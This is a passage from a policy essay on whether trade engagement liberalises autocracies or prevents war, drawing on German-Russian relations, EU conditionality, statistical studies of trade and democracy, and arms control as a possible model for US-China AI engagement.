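The best-known product of this period was Nord Stream, a pair of gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder backed the first in 2005 and took a post with the pipeline company soon after leaving office. The first pipeline opened in 2011. European companies signed up to the second in 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea, and Angela Merkel's government let it go ahead. Construction finished in 2021, but the second pipeline never went into service. Chancellor Olaf Scholz stopped its certification on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale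 invasion of Ukraine.

Germany depended on Russia more than its overall trade figures showed. In 2021 Russia accounted for only 2.3 percent of German foreign trade, but it supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas imports, half its hard coal and 35 percent of its oil. The Russian state company Gazprom had also owned Germany's largest gas store, at Rehden, since 2015. Rehden held about a fifth of the country's storage capacity, and Gazprom let it run almost empty before the invasion.

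Germany was the weaker partner in the short run, although its economy was more than twice the size of Russia's. Russia could live on its oil income for a while, but German households and chemical plants could not replace piped gas within one winter. Germany resisted a European embargo on Russian gas and kept paying for deliveries after the invasion. Russia then cut the flow through Nord Stream in steps and stopped it at the start of September 2022. The German government announced a fund of up to €200 billion to shield consumers and firms from energy prices.

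Even so, the dependence did not keep Germany neutral. Germany joined the other sanctions, sent weapons to Ukraine and found new gas suppliers faster than most people expected. Russia gained some delay and imposed a large cost on Germany, but it lost its best gas customer.

The pipelines may also have done more specific harm, because each new route around Ukraine reduced what Russia stood to lose by attacking it. If interdependence prevents war, Russia had reason to be careful with Ukraine while Ukrainian pipelines carried most of its gas to Europe. About 120 billion cubic metres crossed Ukraine in 2008. By 2021, with Nord Stream and other routes open, the figure was about 42 billion.

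### What Germans concluded

Steinmeier, by then Germany's president, said in April 2022 that holding on to Nord Stream 2 had clearly been a mistake, and admitted that Germany had ignored warnings from its eastern partners. Joe Kaeser, former head of the engineering company Siemens, said he had been among those who believed in change through trade.

Merkel, by contrast, said in June 2022 that she had never been under the illusion that trade would change Vladimir Putin, and that she had thought it right to keep at least some trade relations. If so, her government's gas policy wasn't meant to change Russia, and its failure to do so doesn't count against her. But she then loses the best excuse for the risk of relying on Russian gas, because a government that expects a hostile supplier to stay hostile has even more reason to limit how much it buys.

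In defense of Bahr's approach, Dembinski and Rogova argued in *Von Bahr lernen?* (2019) that pressure on Russia since Crimea had not achieved its aims either, and that separating areas of possible cooperation from the main dispute could reduce tension. Bahr held to his view to the end. In his last major speech, given in Moscow in July 2015, he said that Ukraine could have stable security only with Russia and not against it (Bild, *Stabilität nur gemeinsam mit Moskau*, 2015). Brandt had said nearly the same words about Germany in 1963. They were true then, because the Soviet Union had hundreds of thousands of troops in East Germany. Applied to Ukraine in 2015, they meant offering Russia a say in the future of a country it had just seized part of.

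### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan are the standard examples of trade leading to democracy. South Korea's exports grew from about $55 million in 1962 to about $47 billion in 1987, the year its military-backed government accepted direct presidential elections. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, lifted martial law the same year, after nearly four decades. Taiwan's voters elected the whole legislature in 1992 and the president in 1996.

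The sequence fits the classic argument, but the years in between fit it badly, because South Korean rule became harsher as exports boomed. In 1972 President Park Chung-hee gave himself almost unlimited power, and in 1980 the army killed well over a hundred people while suppressing an uprising in Gwangju. If trade was pushing the country toward democracy, it did so slowly and with long reversals. Singapore became richer than either country and trades far more relative to its size, yet the same party has governed it since 1959.

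Trade contributed most clearly by driving growth. Exports paid for the schools, cities and offices that produced an educated middle class, and in June 1987 office workers joined students in the streets of Seoul. But students, church groups and trade unions had been organizing against military rule for years, and were often imprisoned or tortured for it. In Taiwan, activists founded the Democratic Progressive Party in 1986 while opposition parties were still illegal, and President Chiang Ching-kuo chose not to arrest them.

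Both governments also relied on the United States for their defence. During the June protests President Reagan wrote to South Korea's ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, urging restraint, and the American ambassador warned him against martial law. Members of Congress had been pressing Taiwan on human rights while it depended on American arms. The United States bought almost half of Taiwan's exports in the mid-1980s and about 40 percent of South Korea's. Trade may therefore have mattered partly because it gave the United States leverage, in addition to the security guarantee. China has no such guarantee and does not want one.

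Both ruling camps also kept the presidency at first after giving way. In South Korea, Chun's chosen successor won the 1987 election because the opposition split its vote, and in Taiwan the Kuomintang held the presidency until 2000. If I had to rank the causes, I would say domestic movements and American protection explain the timing better than trade does, because trade had already been growing for 25 years.

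### Membership as a reward

The EU made a more explicit bargain with the former communist countries of Eastern Europe. In Copenhagen in 1993, its leaders agreed that these countries could join if they had stable institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities, along with a working market economy. The EU's executive, the European Commission, reported regularly on each candidate. Those that fell short stayed outside while their neighbours moved ahead.

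*EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz 2007) explains why this could work. Free elections and independent courts reduce rulers' power, so the reward has to be large enough to make up for that loss. The EU's threat to withhold the reward and its promise to deliver it must both be believable. The threat was believable because candidates needed the EU market far more than the EU needed theirs. The promise became believable as negotiations went on and both sides had invested too much to abandon them.

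The Commission, for example, refused to open negotiations with Slovakia, citing among other things the treatment of the opposition and of the Hungarian and Roma minorities. In 1998 the opposition defeated Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar at the polls, and a year later the Commission found that the country met the basic political criteria. Mečiar had not given in to the Commission's demands, but exclusion from the EU probably helped his opponents.

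Schimmelfennig and Scholtz tested the idea on 36 countries in Eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean. For each year from 1988 to 2000, they graded the size and credibility of what the EU offered each country. They then compared that grade with the country's political rights four years later, as scored by Freedom House on a seven-step scale. They also accounted for income, life expectancy, location and trade with the EU.

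Countries with a credible offer of membership scored on average more than three steps higher than countries offered nothing. That figure comes from a simple model that mixes differences between countries with changes within them. When the two scholars compared each country only with itself over time, the estimate fell to about 1.2 steps, which is still substantial. Lesser offers, such as partnership agreements, had no consistent effect. The published version, *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz, 2008), also concludes that EU incentives do not reliably promote democracy without an offer of membership.

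Their result for trade bears most directly on the old slogan. They found that the share of a country's trade that was with the EU "failed completely" to explain democracy, though in a model of year-to-year changes, a rising share was associated with improvement. Income explained democracy much better. As in South Korea, trade may have helped by making countries richer, but that would not show up in this test as an effect of trade.

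The EU may also offer membership only where it expects progress, as *Coming Together or Drifting Apart?* (Börzel and Schimmelfennig, 2016) concedes. The paper notes that most of the ten eastern countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 were already fairly democratic when the EU made its offer in 1993. Its own analysis, which runs to 2012, still finds that a credible offer of membership improved government, though it improved administrative competence more than democracy.

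### Hungary after the reward

Once a country joins the EU, it already has the reward of membership. In 2007 Schimmelfennig and Scholtz assumed that the incentive continued after entry, because the EU can suspend the voting rights of a member that violates democratic norms. By 2016 Börzel and Schimmelfennig had dropped that assumption. Suspension requires the unanimous agreement of the other members, so a single ally can block it.

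Hungary had been one of the most democratic candidates for EU membership when it joined in 2004. Viktor Orbán's party won power in 2010 and rewrote the constitution. Over the next decade, he brought much of the media under friendly control and weakened the courts, while Hungary continued to receive large EU subsidies. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) observed that sending money to governments that were undermining democracy made the problem worse.

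From 2021, a new rule let the EU withhold money from a member state by a qualified majority, so one friendly government could no longer block the decision. In 2022 the EU froze about €6.3 billion in funding for Hungary over corruption and public contracts. Orbán passed some court reforms in 2023 to free other funds, but left his wider system of power in place. He also had leverage, because the EU needed Hungary's vote on aid to Ukraine.

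The EU released the money after Hungarians replaced Orbán with Péter Magyar in an April 2026 election. Turnout was about 80 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (2026). Zsiros (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen says Hungary ‘strengthened the rule of law’* that Magyar's government had met the conditions by September, and the Commission unlocked €4.2 billion. The EU formally ended the curbs in October, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). About €2 billion of the original sum had expired by then.

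Magyar had campaigned on getting the EU funds released, so the freeze may have influenced voters even though it had failed to sway Orbán. A weak economy and corruption scandals also hurt Orbán, and nobody yet knows how many votes he lost because of the freeze. Any such effect depended on Hungary having an election that the government could lose.

### Trade agreements with and without enforceable terms

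EU membership is an unusually large reward. *Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton 2005) examines whether ordinary trade deals could have a similar effect. It studies preferential trade agreements, in which countries give each other better market access than they give outsiders, and divides those that mention human rights into two kinds. Under "hard" terms, a country can lose benefits if it violates the stated principles, while under "soft" terms its benefits don't depend on following them. For example, the treaty of the common market for eastern and southern Africa commits members to human rights, but it gave them no means of penalizing Zimbabwe for political violence.

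Her data cover up to 177 states between 1972 and 2002. She mainly measured repression on a five-level scale of killing, torture and political imprisonment, based on Amnesty International's annual reports. She compared the scores of members and non-members the following year, allowing for how repressive each state already was, its income, its political system and other differences.

States with hard agreements were more likely to improve. For a government at level 4, where murder and torture are common, the chance of moving to a milder level within a year was about 44 percent without such an agreement and 51 percent with one. Most states that improved moved only one level. Hafner-Burton concludes that hard terms bring small, gradual gains, while soft terms and human rights treaties have no reliable effect.

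The contrast between hard and soft agreements is less firm than it sounds. In her main model, their estimated effects are about the same size, but the estimate for soft agreements is less precise, so she can't rule out that their effect is zero. The difference is somewhat clearer on two other measures of repression. In the same data, countries that traded more tended to have less killing and torture, but there was no such link between trade and civil liberties.

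Hafner-Burton's cases illustrate the mechanism. After the 1994 genocide, European aid to Rwanda depended on respect for basic rights. When Rwandan soldiers massacred refugees while clearing a camp, the European Commission suspended payment and demanded arrests. The government resisted, then agreed in 1995 to prosecute those responsible, and the money resumed. France had kept up its own aid during the suspension. Pakistan passed a law against child labour while the EU was considering a ban on some of its exports. Zimbabwe chose to lose its benefits rather than comply. With China and Russia, Hafner-Burton writes, the states offering the benefits lacked the resolve to use them as leverage, as the United States had shown in 1994.

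A country granting trade preferences can also distort the test by pursuing interests other than human rights. ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* describes how Mauritania regained American trade preferences after taking steps against slavery, but also after recognizing Israel and breaking with Iraq.

Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, raise the more basic objection that perhaps only governments that already intend to avoid repression accept terms that could hurt them. The EU's agreement with Chile, for example, had hard terms that neither side expected to need. Spilker and Böhmelt first reproduced Hafner-Burton's result with data extended to 2009. They then matched each country-year under a hard agreement with a similar country-year without one, and the effect on repression disappeared.

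Hafner-Burton had anticipated the problem and found that repressive states joined hard agreements about as often as others, and that the typical joiner was a poor country becoming more democratic. That answers part of the objection, but such a country might well have improved anyway. In their reply, Spilker and Böhmelt matched on trade, democracy and treaty ratification but not on past repression, and their estimate is too uncertain to exclude an effect as large as hers. A small average effect remains possible.

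An average may also hide important differences between countries. Donno and Neureiter (2018), in *Can human rights conditionality reduce repression?*, found that the EU's human rights clauses were associated with better treatment of citizens only in countries heavily dependent on EU aid. Jung (2025), in a working paper, finds that EU conditions have less effect where a country has close trade ties with partners that set no human rights conditions. Stricter wording made no significant difference to compliance.

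### What separates the cases

| Case | Reward | Could the giver withdraw it? | Which side depended more? | Did the demand threaten the rulers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1963–89 | Loans, trade, payments | Yes, deal by deal | East Germany | No | Prisoners freed, border eased, no wider reform |
| Russia, 2005–22 | Gas sales, investment | Only at great cost | Germany, for gas | Few clear demands | War in Ukraine |
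| Rwanda, 1994–95 | Aid | Yes | Rwanda | No | Agreed to prosecute soldiers |
| EU candidates, 1993–2007 | Membership | Yes, until entry | The candidates | Seldom, for governments that were already democratic | Reform, partly under way already |
| Hungary, 2010–26 | Subsidies | Hardly before 2021 | Hungary for money, the EU for votes | Yes | Limited reform until voters changed the government |

Nobody can measure how much each condition matters, because there are so few cases and the conditions tend to occur together, but some comparisons help. Hungary had a large reward at stake both before and after 2004, but afterward the EU could no longer easily take it away, and Orbán's hold on power came to depend on the practices the EU objected to. East Germany and Rwanda received much less than Hungary did, and they complied with demands that left their rulers in place. So even a large reward may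 fail if the demand is not modest in Haass and O'Sullivan's sense. Börzel and Schimmelfennig cite earlier research that found the same pattern in EU conditions.

China would be a hard case on every count. No outside power can offer it anything like EU membership, it has other trading partners, and it can hurt a country that cuts off trade with it. Judging by these cases, demands narrower than political liberalization might have a better chance of success.

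Dependence is the condition that a government can most easily check in advance, provided it looks at particular goods and how fast each side could replace them. Germany could have seen its own dependence in published import figures, which showed Russia's share of its gas rising years before the invasion of Ukraine. The same check applies to selling AI chips in the hope of making Chinese companies dependent on them.

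## What do statistical studies find about trade and political change?

A single country's history, such as South Korea's, can't show how much of its political change came from trade, so economists and political scientists have compared many countries over long periods. Eichengreen and Leblang (2006), in *Democracy and Globalization*, count four times as many democracies in 2002 as in 1975, while world trade grew from 7.7 to 19.5 percent of economic output. These trends are consistent with the case for engagement, but they don't establish that either one caused the other.

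### Why the raw figures mislead

One problem is reverse causation, meaning that democracy may cause trade. Elected governments often cut tariffs soon after taking office, and foreign investors tend to trust them more. In *Democracy and Capital Flows* (2025), economists at the University of Nottingham and the International Monetary Fund estimate that becoming a democracy raises the flow of foreign capital into a country by 40 to 50 percent within two decades. When open economies have elected governments, the openness may therefore be a result of democracy rather than its cause.

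Growth also makes the political effect of trade hard to measure. A country that builds good schools may get richer, trade more and see its citizens demand elections, and trade will then appear to have caused the demands when the schools did. Comparing only countries with similar incomes could help, but it would hide any political effect that trade has by raising incomes. Politics also affects income. A recent paper co-written by Larch cites estimates that becoming a democracy raises income per person by 20 to 30 percent in the long run.

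### How an instrument works

Researchers can't assign trade to countries at random, so they look for an instrument, a source of variation in trade that politics did not cause.

*Economic Integration and Democracy* (Tabellini and Magistretti, 2020) uses the spread of air freight as a natural experiment on trade and democracy. Japan and China are about as far apart by sea as by air, but a ship from Japan to France has to travel roughly twice as far as a plane. When jets made air freight cheap, trade between Japan and France stood to grow more than trade between Japan and China. That difference came from geography and engineering, and no government chose it in order to become more or less democratic.

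Suppose, for example, that cheap air freight raises trade by 30 percent in a country far from its main partners by sea, and by 10 percent in a country close to them. Over the same years, the first country gains 3 points on a democracy scale and the second gains 2. Aviation therefore raised the first country's trade by 20 percentage points more, and that country gained 1 more point of democracy, so each extra percentage point of trade growth appears to add 0.05 points. The calculation excludes trade that grew for other reasons, such as a reforming government, because political change might have caused that growth.

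The method works only if air freight changed how much countries trade and affected politics only through trade. Researchers can check the first assumption, but they can't fully check the second. Planes carry students, tourists and exiles as well as cargo, so if a returning student starts a protest movement, researchers using this method will wrongly attribute its political effects to trade.

### Location as an instrument

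The older studies used geography alone to predict how much each country would trade, because countries near large markets trade more than remote ones, whatever their politics. *The Impact of International Trade on Democracy* (López-Córdova and Meissner, 2008) compared this predicted trade with democracy in three periods across about 130 years.

They found a positive effect, which was very large for the decades after the Second World War. They estimated that if trade rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely countries differ), countries such as Indonesia, Russia and Venezuela could eventually become as democratic as the United States. Russia and Venezuela are odd examples, because they export mainly oil and gas. The 2005 version, *The Globalization of Trade and Democracy, 1870-2000*, notes that oil producers do not seem to become more democratic by exporting more oil.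 The evidence for the years before 1914 is thin. It covers only 23 countries in 1910, and many of the yearly estimates are too imprecise to rule out the possibility that trade had no effect.

Eichengreen and Leblang used yearly data from 1870 to 2000, with each country's average distance from world markets as the instrument for trade. In their main model, doubling trade as a share of output raises the chance that a country is a democracy by about 12 percentage points (the coefficient on the logarithm of trade is 0.174, and 0.174 × ln 2 ≈ 0.12). The effect was more than twice as large before 1914.

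Eichengreen and Leblang then looked separately at how trade affects existing democracies and existing autocracies. In both groups, countries that traded more were more likely to keep their system of government. They call this consistent with their earlier results, which overstates the fit. The finding suggests that much of the overall link may come from trade helping democracies survive, whereas engagement with China was supposed to change an autocracy. The result isn't solid, since it faded when they also controlled for openness to foreign finance, but it doesn't support the idea that opening an autocracy's economy tends to open its politics.

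Location is a questionable instrument for trade because it also captures other ways that neighbours influence each other's politics. Many of the countries closest to world markets are in Europe, where these have included armies, broadcasts and offers of EU membership. Eichengreen and Leblang, however, saw no obvious reason why remoteness should affect politics directly, and pointed out that New Zealand and Turkmenistan are both remote despite their very different politics.

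Their estimate of the reverse effect, that of democracy on trade, shows how badly a flawed instrument can distort a result. They relied partly on whether a country had been a British colony. Taken literally, their main coefficient means that becoming a democracy multiplies a country's trade share by about 60. A likelier explanation is that former British colonies trade more for other reasons, such as a shared language and similar commercial law.

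### Studies that find no effect, or a harmful one

In *Rule of Law, Democracy, Openness, and Income*, Rigobon and Rodrik (2005) estimated the effect of trade on democracy without instruments of this kind. They split countries into groups, such as former colonies and the rest, in which trade and politics vary by different amounts. When trade varies more in one group, the extra variation reveals the effect of trade. This works only if a given change in trade has the same effect on democracy in both groups, and that assumption is the method's weak point.

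Some statistical studies have found that openness to trade reduces democracy but strengthens the rule of law. These results are compatible because a government that wants foreign business has good reason to make its courts predictable, and it can do that without letting voters remove it, as Singapore has shown. Engagement might therefore bring one part of political liberalization, legal limits on officials, while doing nothing for elections or even setting them back.

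Other studies disagree just as much. Eichengreen and Leblang's survey of earlier work includes one study that found a negative effect on democracy (Li and Reuveny, covering 127 countries from 1970 to 1996), two that found no effect, and one by Rudra that found a positive effect only where social spending was high or rising. In *Tariff revenues matter for democratization*, Balcázar and Ch (2022) cite a 2009 review by the political scientists Milner and Mukherjee as finding the tests inconclusive. For developing countries, there is much stronger evidence that democracy leads to open trade than that open trade leads to democracy.

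Balcázar and Ch also suggest why trade might help rulers. Between 1870 and 1913 many governments depended on tariffs, which in Argentina supplied more than 90 percent of revenue. More trade brought more money to whoever held power, which gave rulers a stronger reason to stay in power. Where farmland was plentiful, exports also enriched landowners, who were usually the ruling class, while cheap imports hurt the manufacturers who challenged them.

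One study used the change from sail to steam as its instrument, since steam shortened some routes much more than others because sailing ships had to follow the winds. On average, tariff revenue had no clear effect on democracy. In countries rich in land, a 1 percent rise in revenue reduced political competition by about a third of a standard deviation. An effect that large is hard to believe, because revenue was growing by about 10 percent a year and political competition would soon have vanished. The direction is more plausible, and it bears on the last step of the classic argument, in which the regime yields, because trade can fund a regime's resistance as well as the people pressing it to change.

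### Does it matter who the partner is?

These studies mostly treated all trade alike. In *Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy*, Tabellini and Magistretti (2024) separated trade by partner. They followed 116 countries from 1960 to 2015 and measured democracy with the Polity score, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). Air freight changed trade over time, so they could compare each country with its own past, which is hard to do using fixed distances.

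Trade with democracies raised the score, and trade with autocracies had no detectable effect. All of the gain came from countries that started out as autocracies, as supporters of engagement would hope. The headline estimate is that an 80 percent increase in trade with democracies raises the score by about four points, roughly the gap between Turkey and Senegal in 2015. That seems to treat a rise of 0.8 in the logarithm of trade as an 80 percent increase. Trade would actually have to grow to about 2.2 times its old level to raise the score by four points, and a true 80 percent increase would raise it by just under three. The four-point effect could also plausibly be less than one point or more than seven.

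The economists then looked for the mechanism and found little support for the classic argument. The effect hardly changed when they controlled for income per person. It was no weaker in countries that depended on natural resources, where a new middle class should have gained less from trade. If anything, trade with democracies was associated with less schooling.

The benefit came from imports, not exports, especially imports from partners that were growing fast, spent heavily on public services and had long been democratic. Tabellini and Magistretti infer that people who see good products from successful democracies come to think better of democratic institutions. In a longer version of the paper, they found that people who grew up while their country's trade with democracies was increasing supported democracy more than others in the same country did.

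Eastern Europe could be driving the result, because air freight increased predicted trade the most there and communist rule collapsed around 1990 for many other reasons. But the result held when members of the EU or of the former Soviet Union were excluded. The instrument also did not predict migration, study abroad, foreign investment or book translations, though data were lacking to test tourism. A check on timing was less reassuring. After a country's first large jump in predicted trade with democracies, its score rose by about 1.7 points within ten years, but the rise was never statistically significant.

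This is the strongest evidence for engagement, but the effect depends on the partner's appeal, which can fade. The two economists point out that growth has slowed and inequality has risen in many Western democracies since the early 2000s, while China has offered the world a different model.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Sample | Method | Effect of trade on democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
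| López-Córdova and Meissner | Three periods over 130 years | Location as instrument | Large and positive where workers have enough capital |
| Eichengreen and Leblang | 14 countries in 1870, 156 by 1998 | Distance from markets as instrument | Positive overall, but open autocracies tended to last |
| Rigobon and Rodrik | Countries grouped by colonial past and by geography | Differences in fluctuation between groups | Negative; positive for the rule of law |
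| Balcázar and Ch | 1870–1913 | Change from sail to steam as instrument | Tariff revenue: none on average, negative in land-rich countries |
| Tabellini and Magistretti | 116 countries, 1960–2015 | Air freight as instrument | Positive for trade with democracies only |

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Comparing rich, central countries with poor, remote ones in the same year reflects centuries of history, while following each country through time captures only recent change. Studies that use an instrument also estimate only the effect of the trade that the instrument created. Steamships carried grain and cloth for landowners, whereas planes carry electronics and fashion for consumers, and the two kinds of trade need not have the same political effects.

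The studies conflict most sharply over the role of capital per worker, meaning the machines and buildings that each worker has to use. López-Córdova and Meissner found that trade promotes democracy only where capital per worker is high, perhaps because trade then benefits the middle class. *Trade and Democracy* (2015), which covers 142 countries from 1960 to 2007, reports almost the opposite, with trade promoting democracy where labour is abundant and harming it where capital is abundant. It concludes that the evidence is weak because the results changed with the method. China in 2000 had a vast workforce and little capital per worker, so the first finding would predict that trade would not promote democracy there, while the second would predict that it would.

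### Income and democracy

Other studies test individual links in the chain from trade to political change. The link from trade to income holds up fairly well. Cerdeiro and Komaromi (2017), economists at the International Monetary Fund, used geography as an instrument for trade and found that trade raises income, with no sign that it increases inequality.

The link from income to democracy is much weaker. Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones, and Rowen based his forecast for China on that pattern. But *Income and Democracy* (2008), by Acemoglu, Johnson and two co-authors, found that countries did not generally become more democratic as they grew richer. The result held when they used two instrumental variables for income. The paper suggests that history set countries on different paths long ago, some of which led to both wealth and democracy. Among former European colonies,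 the correlation between income and democracy disappeared once the analysis accounted for this history.

Political scientist Daniel Treisman partly revived the link between income and democracy in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015). He found that higher income goes with more democracy over 10 to 20 years, mostly because richer autocracies are more likely to open up after a leader falls from power. In the short run, growth helps the leader survive. Consistent with this, *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011) uses rainfall, which no government controls, to show that droughts in sub-Saharan Africa made moves toward democracy more likely. A trade boom could therefore prolong a regime for years even if it improved the country's chances of democracy later.

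### What happens when censorship is lifted

Clinton expected the Internet to bring Chinese people information that their government could not control. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested part of this idea in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). In 2015, they began an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving a randomly chosen group a free tool for getting around the censors. Random selection removes the bias that instrumental variables only reduce, because the students who received the tool did not differ systematically from the others.

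Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students who were offered the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also temporarily paid some students for correct answers to quizzes about stories in the foreign press. Many of these students kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less, grew more pessimistic about the economy and were more likely to plan to leave China.

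The information changed students' minds, but few looked for it, and those who found it passed little on to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. The participants were students at elite universities, and the experiment measured attitudes and plans, not protests. Still, it weakens the assumption that giving people access to information is enough to change their views.

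### How a state can answer pressure

For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched more than 9,000 reports of unrest in China with records of almost three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition software and more of the cameras that go with it.

The study used weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Protests are more common when good weather makes it easy to gather outdoors, but good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also later wrote more software, for commercial customers as well as the police, and became more likely to export.

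The study gives direct evidence about the step the whole argument depends on. Public pressure led officials to buy better tools of control, and those purchases helped build an export industry. The study is limited because news reports miss some protests in a censored country, and because local disputes over land or wages are easier to contain than a national movement would be. But the technology changes what older cases can teach, since South Korea's rulers in 1987 had to put police on the streets to find out who was marching.

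### Trade and war

The claim that trade prevents war needs separate evidence, and the raw figures on it are also misleading. Neighbours trade a lot with each other and fight each other more than distant countries do, which makes trade appear to cause war. There is also a bias in the other direction, because governments that expect a war may cut trade beforehand, making it seem that trade had kept the peace.

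Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008). They found that two countries that traded more with each other were less likely to let a dispute escalate into fighting, while countries that traded more with the rest of the world were more likely to let one escalate. The effects were largest between countries close to each other, and they held up when the economists used instrumental variables.

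The reason is that a country with other trading partners has less to lose from a war with one of them. Suppose a country sells goods worth $10 billion a year to its neighbour. If it has no other customers, a war could cost it all $10 billion. If it trades widely, it might sell $7 billion of those goods elsewhere and lose only $3 billion. Its leaders then have less reason to make concessions in a crisis, and a bluff is more likely to end in a war.

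Joining the WTO increased China's trade with the United States and with nearly everyone else. On this theory, that both strengthened and weakened the restraint on each side, and the net effect could have gone either way. The finding also qualifies Christensen's argument that production networks across many countries have kept the peace in East Asia. Such networks restrain a government if a war would break the whole network, but much less if the government can fight one partner and keep trading with the others.

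In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the amount of trade matters less than whether leaders expect it to continue. In his view, a state that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace as long as it expects the trade to last, but if it expects to be cut off, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight while it still can. His best-known case is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States. Washington froze Japanese assets in July 1941, which in effect ended the oil sales, and Japan attacked in December.

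The United States cut off Japan's oil in response to its war in China and its advance into Indochina, so fear of losing trade explains when Japan attacked better than it explains why Japan was conquering its neighbours in the first place. Copeland rightly looks for leaders' expectations in records of what they wrote and said, but leaders close to war voice many fears, and a historian has to judge which ones influenced their decisions. Still, if Copeland is right, a policy that alternates between opening and closing trade may be more dangerous than consistently doing either.

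### What an average can say about China

Averages are most useful before anyone knows how a case will turn out. A forecaster in 2000 with no specific knowledge of China could have started from what usually happens when an autocracy opens its economy. With the research available now, that forecaster would have predicted a small political gain at best, with a large chance of none.

China's trade rose from about 24 percent of its output in 1990 to about 64 percent in 2006. If its trade with democracies grew in proportion, the logarithm of that trade rose by about 0.98. Multiplying this by the most favourable estimate, Tabellini and Magistretti's coefficient of 4.98, gives a predicted gain of about 4.9 points on the Polity scale. That would have raised China's score from −7 in 1990 to about −2, still below the level at which they count a country as a democracy. China's actual score stayed at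 −7.

That does not refute their estimate, which is an average across countries whose trade grew because of air freight. Their instrument predicts only a small increase in China's trade with democracies. China's trade grew mostly because of its own reforms, cheap labour and container ports, so its experience contributes little to the estimate. China also became known for its exports, while the political benefit in their data came from imports.

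China's size also makes these findings harder to apply to it. The studies generally give China the same weight as Togo, so a result can hold for a hundred small states and fail for the country that matters most to American policy. Small states mostly have to adapt to conditions abroad, but China can influence them. It can punish a trading partner that criticizes it, as it did Australia in 2020, and it sells its technology and promotes its political model abroad. Tabellini and Magistretti propose that researchers examine whether trade with China has slowed the spread of democracy elsewhere, which would mean that engagement changed China's trading partners.

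An average across countries also can't show how China would have changed politically without trade. Researchers can compare Ghana with several countries of similar size, income and history, but for China they would need another state of a billion people under a Leninist party, one that stayed out of world markets after 1980, and none exists. India is as large but was already a democracy. The Soviet Union was closed and nuclear-armed, but it collapsed while trying to reform.

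## Is trade the right comparison for AI, or is arms control?

Anyone forecasting what AI engagement will achieve has to rely on a reference class, a set of past cases that in this instance resemble it only in part. The hope that trade would liberalize China belongs to a class with a poor record. Supporters of AI talks usually prefer the comparison with arms control, in which rivals who distrust each other agree on limits and safety rules for weapons that endanger them both.

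Arms control is the closer match for talks and joint research, though not for chip sales.

| | Trade | Arms control | AI engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Freer politics at home, restraint abroad | Fewer accidents, limits on weapons | Fewer accidents and less misuse; for chip sales, dependence |
| Number of actors | Tens of thousands of firms | Usually two governments and their armed forces | Two governments, perhaps two dozen leading developers, and many smaller ones |
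| Does the demand threaten the regime? | Yes, where the aim is liberalization | Seldom, if the limits are equal | Hardly for incident reports; possibly for limits that would preserve an American lead |
| Time to results | Decades | Two years for rules at sea, about eight for missile defence | Unknown, while new models appear every few months |
| How easily can a government reverse the step? | Slowly, at high cost to its own firms | Quickly on paper; weapons take years to build | Talks can stop in a day; nobody can recall knowledge or delivered chips |
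| How well can each side see compliance? | Well for tariffs, less well for freedoms | Well for missiles and radars, badly for germ weapons | Large data centres are visible, but what runs inside them is not |
| Does the contact strengthen the rival? | Yes, through income and technology | Little, if it stays with safety | Chips do directly; some safety research may |

Arms control has a better record where violations are easy to see. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed one treaty limiting missile defences and another banning biological weapons. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar that broke the missile defence treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme ever known. A limit on the size of data centres would be easier to verify, like the missile defence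 treaty, than a limit on what developers train in them, which would be more like the biological weapons ban.

### Scientists and the missile treaty

The Pugwash Conferences, which began in Canada in 1957, are the best-known case of technical contact between nuclear rivals. They brought together scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries to discuss nuclear weapons without official authority. Admirers credit them with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the American and Soviet governments gave up nationwide defences against missiles.

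American scientists had concluded that missile defences were dangerous. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and either could destroy 800 of the other's by striking first. Without defences, the victim can still retaliate with 200 warheads, which is enough to deter the attack. If the attacker has a defence that stops 200 warheads, it might expect to survive striking first, and in a crisis both sides know this. The cheapest remedy is to build more warheads, so defences also accelerate the arms race.

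The Americans put this argument to Soviet scientists in 1964. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, two of those scientists then helped persuade their government. They were Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences. *Communicators in the Cold War* goes further, claiming that Pugwash and a related study group radically changed the Soviet leadership's position.

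Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* checks each step of the story, relying mainly on research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The evidence that contact changed scientists' minds is strong. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who knew him attributed the change to informal meetings in between. Those meetings would probably not have happened without Pugwash, because Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss security.

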